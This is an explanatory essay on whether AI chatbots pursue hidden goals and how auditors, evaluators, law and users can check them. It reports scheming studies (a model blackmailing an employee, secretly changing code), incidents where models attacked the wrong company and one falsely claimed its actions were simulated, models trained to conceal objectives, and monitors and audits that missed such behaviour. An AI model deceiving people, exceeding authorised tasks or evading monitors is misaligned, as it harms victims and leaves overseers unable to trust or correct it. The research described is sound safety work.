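Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks. Shelving a release is expensive, so OpenAI presumably took the results seriously. But a model can deceive people to cover up a failed task as well as to protect an aim of its own, and it is unclear from the reports which this model was doing. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

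### The lesson of the signing apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers were prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

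Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that researchers studying scheming rely on anecdotes, often lack comparison conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their findings in language that assumes the models have beliefs and desires. In one much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a test meant to keep out robots. But a researcher had suggested the hiring site, and had operated the browser because the model couldn't.

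Summerfield and colleagues' objection to experiments is more serious, because it applies to many studies at once. In a typical test, researchers tell a model to achieve some goal at all costs, then let it discover that it can succeed only by doing something wrong. In one study, the model blackmailed an employee who was having an affair. The study's designers acknowledged that they had blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model in such a test to an actor playing a gangster, whose conduct on stage is little evidence of how he treats his friends.

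Some researchers suggest checking whether a model's suspicious behaviour also appears in mundane scenarios. A model that is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better may waver between the two. A model that is told both to finish some sums and to shut itself down may waver for the same reason, but only the second case gets news coverage. In another experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. That result doesn't rule out the ordinary explanation that models follow instructions.

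Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who ran the blackmail study, have since described simulations in which models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These scenarios were also invented. They show that the models can behave this way, but not how often they would in situations that weren't designed to invite it.

The 2026 incidents answer some of the complaints that Summerfield and colleagues made in July 2025. The victims were real, nobody had scripted the attacks on them, and Anthropic compared altered transcripts with unaltered ones and counted the results. But their boring explanation still accounts for much of what the models did, because Anthropic had told them to break into a computer. The models went on after seeing signs that they had reached the wrong one, but a bias towards finishing the job is enough to explain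 that without a hidden goal.

### Steady aims or a hot mess?

A model that pursues a goal should err in the same direction again and again, while a muddled one should err in all directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this idea to measure what kind of mistakes models make. They ask a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average:

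Error = Bias² + Variance

What they call error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right price for a kettle is £30, and three chatbots give these answers:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £40 every time | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| £20 half the time, £40 half the time | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| £30 half the time, £50 half the time | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

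Hägele and colleagues measured how much of AI models' error came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts, rather than from consistent bias. They tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but often less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

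Critics replied that the measure has little to do with whether a model is dangerous. Because it is a share, it doesn't measure how large the errors are, and a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. A skilled poker player would count as incoherent, since good players vary their moves at random. Critics also thought the main result might be trivial. Harder questions take longer and produce more random mistakes, so the share of variance would rise even if a hidden bias stayed the same. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't fully solve this, because a long chain of reasoning can make more wrong answers look plausible.

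One of the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for safety. But he defended the basic idea, arguing that a scheming model would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. That is right for a goal that often affects the answers, but the measure is almost useless for detecting one that rarely does. Suppose the chatbot from earlier gets 200 answers in 10,000 wrong and steers its user in one more. If the 200 mistakes are entirely random and the steering is entirely consistent, error-incoherence is 200 ÷ 201, or 99.5%, so the chatbot's errors would look almost completely random even though it has a hidden goal.

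Hägele and colleagues acknowledge in their revised summary that they need tasks with known right answers, which limits what they can say about hidden objectives. They also distinguish bias that arises when a model departs from what its training rewarded from bias that arises when the training rewarded the wrong thing. They think their tasks involved little of the second kind, and they say their results make reward hacking relatively more important to study. Their paper is therefore evidence against the idea that models spontaneously develop grand aims, but it does very little to weaken Christiano's worry.

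The security incidents don't look very incoherent either, because the models consistently pursued the tasks they were assigned. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions over many hours toward one objective, and all four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong company.

The paper shows that averaging several answers to the same question divides the variance by the number of answers but does not change the bias. If the kettle buyer asks the chatbot in four fresh conversations what a decent kettle should cost and averages the figures, she will remove much of the random error, but any bias will remain.

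### What has turned up in ordinary use

Users themselves noticed the best-documented unintended tendencies in everyday AI products. GPT-4o flattered people because training had rewarded it for winning their approval, and Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions, probably because of what it had learned about who owned it. GPT-4o's pursuit of approval counts as a goal of its own, but it was shallow and easy to spot, and the model did not try to disguise it.

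Nobody has documented a commercially available model that kept a lasting goal of its own secret from its users. This would be stronger evidence against hidden goals if someone had searched thoroughly. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, drawn heavily from its own testing and training, for unauthorised internet access. That search would have missed a conversation in which a model persuaded a user to buy an unsuitable product.

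Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the four incidents is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems right for someone who only asks questions, but it is less clear for someone who gives an agent a job to do unsupervised. Suppose the buyer tells an agent to get her a particular kettle for under £30 by Friday, and no shop has one. On the evidence so far, she has little reason to fear that the agent secretly favours a kettle manufacturer for reasons of its own, and more reason to fear that it will invent a discount code, or use a card she never meant it to touch, and then justify this as within the rules.

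## Can anyone outside the company check?

The easiest way for the kettle buyer to check a chatbot for a hidden goal is to ask it, but she would learn little from either a yes or a no. Specialists have better methods, and researchers have tested some of these by planting goals in models and seeing whether auditors could find them.

### Asking the chatbot

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary open-weight model from Meta, 22 yes-or-no questions about goals and training. Nobody had planted a goal in the model, but it wrongly answered yes to four of the questions. For example, it answered that it had a hidden objective and a goal that users weren't meant to know about. When the researchers asked whether it had a "secret objective", it answered no.

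They put the same questions to a version with a planted goal of exploiting flaws in the automatic scoring used in training. This version also answered yes when asked if it had a hidden objective and no when asked if it had a secret one. Its planted goal made yes the right answer to 11 of the questions, but it answered yes to only 3 of them. It also falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world. Both models gave the same answer to "Do you have a hidden objective?", so that answer couldn't help anyone tell them apart.

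Newer models make this mistake less often. In a related test, Llama wrongly admitted to four behaviours that nobody had trained into it between 17.5% and 20% of the time, while two recent models from the Chinese company Alibaba did so 0% to 2.5% of the time. But pressure can still produce false confessions. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, pressed a model with no planted goal to name one, and it often invented a goal of keeping users engaged or promoting its developer. Many people already suspect chatbots of these goals, and a model trained on what people write could easily repeat the suspicion. A screenshot of a chatbot "admitting" that it works for advertisers is therefore poor evidence that it does.

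A denial is no better, because whoever writes the system prompt can tell the chatbot to deny everything. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to pursue a hidden objective and keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to book a group of visitors only on American Airlines flights, even though those flights cost far more. When questioned afterwards, it never admitted to having a hidden objective.

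Li and colleagues then tried to train the model to admit its hidden objectives. They gave it 770 short examples in which it answered a school-level factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. None of the examples mentioned hidden goals. The researchers used a score that combines how many of the hidden objectives the model admitted with how many of its admissions were true, where 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0 to 0.98 across four tasks, and the model falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task. However, it still pursued the objectives as successfully as before.

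This is a promising tool for a company or an auditor who can retrain a model, but customers can't retrain one. A company that had written the hidden objective itself would also have little reason to use the tool. The model could read each of these objectives in its instructions, whereas a goal that arose in training has no such text. Cooney and colleagues think even an honest model could probably have an unwanted goal without being aware enough of it to report it.

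They also tested programs designed to detect when a model is lying. They trained 13 models to hide something. One model assumed that the user was a woman, tailored its answers accordingly and denied knowing the user's sex. Three of the detectors used either the model's internal numbers or the probabilities it gave to possible answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork, these had scored 0.81 to 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie, but they scored 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. A fourth detector, which read the model's private reasoning, scored 0.82, but the researchers had deliberately built models whose reasoning revealed what they were hiding.

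The buyer can learn more by testing a chatbot than by asking it about itself. She can paste in the specifications of two kettles, ask which is better value, and then ask again in a new conversation with the brand names swapped. If the chatbot keeps recommending the same brand despite the swap, she has found a bias, though not necessarily a goal. A consumer organisation could run this test on hundreds of products and repeat it whenever a manufacturer started or stopped advertising with the chatbot's owner. That would come close to the payment test that a single customer can't run.

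### Looking for planted goals

We can measure how well auditors find hidden goals only if someone already knows what those goals are. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted the scoring programs used in training would reward, including things they rewarded by mistake. For example, the model had learned that these programs gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

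Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its goal was. Three could examine its internal numbers and search its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send it messages and read the replies, and did not find the goal. This test of one model by four teams can't show which kind of access mattered most, because the fourth team lacked both. But ordinary users have the same limited access as the fourth team, with less time and expertise.

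Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a similar exercise on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to a particular country. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either conversations that showed the behaviour or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2), each with one hidden behaviour.

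The auditor was itself an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right. The researchers repeated every audit 16 times and compared 13 sets of tools, including these:

| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
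|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Adjusting the model's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Summaries of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Many replies whose first words a second model had written | 51.6% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools all used a second model to produce a wide variety of prompts, and none needed access to the internals of the model being tested. This is encouraging for outsiders, although most companies don't let customers use their models in all of these ways. The tools that examined internals helped somewhat with the easier models but not the harder ones.

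Tools also differed in what they found. Ordinary chat exposed a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. The ready-made conversations exposed the concern for animal welfare in 37 audits and the deference in 41. An audit that relies on one method can therefore miss something that another would probably catch.

Success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents. On models that had learned from examples, it was only modestly better than ordinary chat, and its advantage largely disappeared when the training against confessing was stronger. An accidental goal would probably resemble these harder cases. For example, training rewarded GPT-4o for winning approval without giving it documents that described a flatterer.

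These percentages can't be read directly as the chance that a real audit would succeed. A company's own auditors may have a stronger model and more time, but the agent in this experiment knew there was something to find and had ten attempts at naming it. Because every model had a hidden behaviour, the results also don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. In general, a goal that a model pursues only in narrow circumstances is harder to find than one that affects most of its answers.

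Prasanna and colleagues tested some of the same models indirectly. They trained a fresh copy of Llama to imitate a secretive model's replies to everyday requests, then questioned the copy. When asked directly, the secretive models revealed their behaviour 22% of the time on average, while the copies revealed it up to 65% of the time. The copies had apparently picked up the behaviour more readily than the habit of hiding it. But the method worked much less well when the copy came from a different base model or the original had undergone the stronger training against confessing. Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that it also remains untested on a model that deliberately outwits its auditors, because nobody has yet built one that does so reliably.

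### From the laboratory to a real release

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its auditing had caught an overt saboteur in a test. By September it had admitted that its pre-release audits gave no warning of that year's security incidents.

These results are consistent. A broad search has many chances to catch a saboteur that makes little effort to hide. The incidents arose when a model faced a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed evidence about whether its surroundings were real, an unusual combination that Anthropic had never tested. Anthropic has since added such a test but expects that other gaps remain.

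Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring software would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably detected this kind of behaviour. A second set of monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst case because it also treated Claude Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated as true. An auditor who relies on a model's own account can make the same mistake.

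### What anyone can read or run

A company can let anyone check an AI system's written instructions by publishing its system prompt. Users found Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump by reading its system prompt, and people don't need technical expertise to recognise an instruction to favour a certain brand. But readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and it won't contain preferences the model acquired in training.

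Publishing a model's weights, the numbers inside it, helps outsiders check for trained preferences, because researchers can then ask the model thousands of questions without the company's permission. AuditBench required an open-weight model to modify. Few members of the public could do this work themselves, but they benefit if universities, journalists and competitors can, because the company can't choose who looks.

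The kettle buyer can still learn little from open weights about a particular shop's chatbot. The shop may have trained the model further or added its own instructions, and testing can't reveal whether the shop has a contract with a manufacturer. Access to a company's accounts may be more useful for finding its goal than access to the weights.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external connection before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that such testing reveals little about how a company uses and supervises its models internally. It argues that companies should host independent evaluators with the same access as employees doing similar work, and notes that nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspectors.

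The first attempts were small. In March 2026 one employee of METR spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

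METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents gives it more access. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially ran for eight weeks from early September, and both sides have to agree to any extension. On 5 December, METR's home page featured its report on the OpenAI incident but none on Anthropic's. Investigations often overrun, so the absence of a report isn't a sign that METR found something worse than Anthropic had described.

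In October Anthropic began a broader arrangement, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible because the assessment was about how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. Readers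 therefore know that important evidence is missing, but have to take METR's word for what it showed.

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, which an evaluator that wanted only to please the company would have had no reason to do. This is some evidence that METR's assessments are worth having. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey the report relied on had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

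Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company couldn't withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would require an auditor with such ties to step aside.

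The published criticisms are some evidence that METR isn't too close to Anthropic, but they don't give it authority over the company. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it can't order the company to do anything, and it has to leave if asked. It also depends on what Anthropic shows it. After completing its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR cautioned that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review.

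Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would make evaluators harder to ignore. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board, and eventually to a government body.

Even on those terms, the kettle buyer would probably not get an answer. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents can access, and whether models behave as intended. The last could uncover a model's own goal, but none of the three would require anyone to look for payments from kettle manufacturers.

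### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must say how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to pass an independent audit. According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois' SB 315 does require a yearly audit to check whether large developers comply with it.

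The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models. The code covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons and loss of control, but the manipulation it addresses is of large populations or powerful decision-makers. The EU's AI Act also prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, though overpaying by £15 for a kettle is unlikely to count as significant.

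Older consumer law addresses the buyer's problem more directly. EU rules forbid a business from hiding that someone paid for a higher place in its search results, and they may well apply to a chatbot that searches for products. A ban gives the company a reason to be honest only if it thinks it could be caught. The authorities can demand contracts and payment records, which neither a customer nor an AI evaluator would normally see.

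They are more likely to know what to demand if an insider tells them. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act, and it requires large developers to provide a way to raise such concerns anonymously. The law wouldn't necessarily protect someone who reported that sponsors were influencing shopping advice, though other employment laws might. Whistleblowers are also little help with a goal that arose in training, since perhaps no one knows about it.

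A draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR, they would not need an invitation. By early December 2026, the bill had not become law.

### Distrust as part of the system

Most people plug in a new kettle without testing the wiring. They can do this because the law sets safety standards, inspectors test products, and manufacturers that sell dangerous ones face penalties. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued in 1998 that societies should institutionalise distrust in this way. If societies build suspicion into rules and inspections, individuals can safely trust each other in daily life. Madison reasoned similarly about checks on officials.

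The legal scholar Johann Laux has applied the idea to the people who oversee AI. Overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, so he wants institutions designed on the assumption that some overseers will fail. His principles include limited terms of office, collective decisions, a duty to give reasons, and review by courts. A handful of evaluators who serve at the company's invitation are only a first step toward meeting those standards.

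Dwork and Minow (2022), in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, use X-rays as an example of how outside oversight can build trust. The public distrusted X-rays at first and demanded regulation, but came to trust them once there were rules, trained professionals and standards that took account of their health effects, even though few patients could check the dose themselves. Dwork and Minow also warn that outside review won't create trust if people don't trust the reviewers. People then face the same problem with the auditor that they had with the company.

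Someone outside the company can ask who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the new payment arrangement may not explain all of the improvement. Audits of AI would also be harder to check this way, since a judgement about a model's goals is harder to repeat than a measurement of smoke.

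METR looks more financially independent than the original Gujarat auditors were. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. According to its *Updates*, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive the loss of any ordinary contract. But AI companies also give it access to their models and computing credit to run them. An evaluator that lost this access would have much less to evaluate, so it may hesitate to offend these companies even when no fee is at stake.

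Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI evaluators lack the kind of detailed rules that constrain an accountant who wants to please a client. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and a good score on a company's tests may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on them. Evaluators therefore have to rely heavily on their own judgement, which outsiders can't assess if the evidence stays secret.

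A layperson can still apply some of the tests Goldman suggested for choosing between experts. She can check whether an evaluator has ever published a conclusion the company would dislike, whether it discloses what the company removed from its reports, and whether the company can end the arrangement at will. METR has done the first two, but the company can end its arrangement with METR at will. She can also look for a second evaluator, with different funders and personal ties, that has reached the same conclusion. For example, agreement between METR and a government institute is stronger evidence than two reports from METR.

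## How strong should the suspicion be?

The kettle buyer will probably have to choose before outside evaluators settle the matter, so she must use the evidence she has to judge how likely a hidden goal is and decide what to do. She can take precautions against a goal she thinks unlikely, just as people lock their doors without expecting a burglar. She could also sensibly do nothing even if she is fairly sure that the chatbot slants its kettle advice, if avoiding the slant would be more trouble than it is worth.

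### From evidence to belief

Bayes' rule specifies how far evidence should shift a credence, which is the probability a person assigns to a claim. The rule is simplest when credences are written as odds. A credence of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

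Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the best photo-storage app, and it recommends one its maker sells, although independent reviewers prefer a rival's. Before asking, she thought there was a 5% chance that the chatbot secretly promotes its maker's products. It might make such a recommendation 50% of the time if it does, and 20% of the time by mistake if it doesn't, because the app is famous. The likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5, so the odds of secret promotion rise from 1:19 to 2.5:19. The probability she assigns to it therefore rises from 5% to 2.5 ÷ 21.5, or about 12%, which still leaves a mistake over seven times as likely.

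If the chatbot had recommended the rival's app, her credence should have fallen to about 3%, because a chatbot with a hidden sales goal would recommend that app only 50% of the time, compared with 80% for a chatbot without one.

These inputs are illustrative, and the likelihood ratio is easy to get wrong. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 models to recommend brands in 42 categories. Anthropic's models named Claude as the best AI assistant in 92% of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15%. But 92 ÷ 15 would be the wrong ratio to use in the formula, because it compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models, not promoters with honest advisers, and a model might favour Claude merely because its training taught it that it is Claude. Parikh also found that Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome browser less often than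 other companies' models did, which is evidence against a general habit of promoting the maker's products.

### Five cases that may be one

Suppose the user gets five such recommendations, for a photo app, a browser, a calendar, a map and an email service. If the five were independent, she could multiply her odds by 2.5 for each one. The odds would become about 98 to 19, and her credence would be 84%.

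But all five recommendations might have the same innocent cause, such as the maker's products being popular and appearing often in the training text. If that cause produced the first recommendation, an honest chatbot would be almost as likely as a dishonest one to make the other four. Their likelihood ratios are then close to 1, so five recommendations are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

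Statisticians have a formula for this loss of information. If *n* pieces of evidence have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent pieces. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied it to nine AI models that judged the same 1,000 or so items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. As a rough guide, the same formula gives the following results for the five recommendations:

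| Correlation between the five cases | Worth how many independent cases | Credence, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 12% |

The user can check for a common cause by asking a rival company's chatbot the same questions. If it also recommends the five products, popularity is the better explanation. The models Parikh studied converged in this way regardless of who made them. They mostly named Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but mostly chose Brooks when asked to recommend one. In three models whose training stages are public, this kind of shift appeared or grew when the models were trained on which of two answers is better, using data that almost never mentioned the brands concerned. A model can therefore come to strongly favor certain brands without anyone trying to promote them.

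### When a check is worth the trouble

Let *c* be the cost of a check, *L* the loss if a hidden goal leads the user astray, and *d* the share of such harms that the check would catch. If *p* is the probability of a harmful hidden goal, checking saves her *p* × *d* × *L* on average. It pays when that exceeds *c*, which means when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*dL*)

Suppose she is about to move some savings on a chatbot's advice. Bad advice could cost her $5,000, and half an hour with an independent guide, which she values at $10, would catch 80% of slanted recommendations. The threshold is 10 ÷ (0.8 × 5,000), or 0.25%, so she should check even if she thinks the odds against a hidden goal are 300 to 1. If she is buying a kettle that might be overpriced by $5, and an equally effective check would take $1 of her time, the threshold is 1 ÷ (0.8 × 5), or 25%. If she thinks there is a 12% chance of a hidden goal,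 she should check the savings advice but not the kettle recommendation.

Strictly, *p* is the chance that a hidden goal will do harm in this decision. It is lower than the chance that the goal exists, because a chatbot that promotes its maker's apps may still give good advice about pensions.

*d* depends on what she checks against, and a second chatbot can be a poor choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share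 more of their mistakes.

Those were honest mistakes, however. There is no reason to expect a rival's chatbot to share a company's sales goal, so it should be better at exposing one than at catching honest mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* offers some support. It describes a trial in which researchers planted serious errors in half of the ChatGPT recommendations they gave to 72 doctors. Doctors who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged across three models from different families, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't. The ratings may have helped because the other models had no part in the planted errors, but the trial can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the accuracy figure.

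### When to refuse altogether

Refusing to use the system protects the user completely, but she also gives up whatever good it would have done. If sound advice would bring her a benefit of *b*, then using it unchecked gains *b* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*. Refusing pays only when

*p* > *b* ÷ (*b* + *L*)

With a benefit of $100 and a possible loss of $5,000, the threshold is 100 ÷ 5,100, or about 2%. That is eight times the threshold for checking. If her credence is between the two, she should use the system and check it.

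The range widens if she relies on the check. If the check costs $10, catches 80% of slanted advice and never rejects good advice, it is worth using the system with the check until *p* reaches about 8% (90 ÷ 1,100). Above that, she needs a better check or another adviser. If the check caught 95% instead, the limit would be about 26%.

The benefit should be measured against her next best source, which may be nearly as good. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. On their own, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who consulted those models did so in fewer than 34.5%. People who used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge, did better than those who consulted a model. Many of those who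 consulted one left out important symptoms or ignored correct suggestions. These models are far behind today's, so the gap may have narrowed, but those participants would have lost nothing by refusing to consult a model.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

These thresholds assume that people can act on their estimates. Researchers distinguish two errors in how people do this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. More suspicion reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, unless people can also tell good advice from bad.

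Over-reliance can be severe. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer the student had given and felt about 95% sure of. Only some students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

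| The chatbot's first four answers | Switched to the wrong answer, with feedback | Switched to the wrong answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

The chatbot's record made no significant difference when students got no feedback. Students who got feedback learned to resist the bad chatbot, but a good record made them easier to mislead. The setting was artificial, since the researchers had told the chatbot to persuade and allowed it to lie, and the students had nothing at stake. Still, the condition without feedback resembles ordinary use, because people seldom find out promptly whether a chatbot was right.

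Experts can also be misled by AI errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. Its advice was correct for the first ten mammograms, which built up its credibility. When its advice was wrong later, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that errors planted in ChatGPT's advice lowered doctors' diagnostic scores by 14 points, even though all the doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically.

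In other studies, doctors rejected advice they should have taken. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, asked doctors to diagnose difficult kidney cases before and after seeing GPT-5's suggestions. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, and the doctor switched to a correct diagnosis in only 85 of them. A wrong suggestion led doctors to abandon only one of their 69 initially correct diagnoses. Doctors with the suggestions reached 57.5% accuracy, compared with 37.2% for doctors without them and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

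GPT-5 misled so few doctors partly because it was usually right. The doctors may also have differed from Jones and colleagues' students because of their expertise and because they saw a fixed suggestion, whereas the students argued with a chatbot. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a one-line hint, the share of students who adopted the wrong answer fell from 42% to 17%. A user who wants to keep her own judgement might therefore ask the chatbot for an answer and its sources rather than debate with it.

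In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had experts review 1,000 serious warnings that an AI system had given to clinicians in Kenya. The experts judged about 92% of the warnings sound, but the clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians at the same clinics lost confidence in the tool after a minority of poor responses, so they ignored many good ones. It is less clear that this harmed patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the system and 2.0% of the others. The difference was not significant, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

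Rejecting a correct machine can be disastrous. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* overrode the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner. The system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

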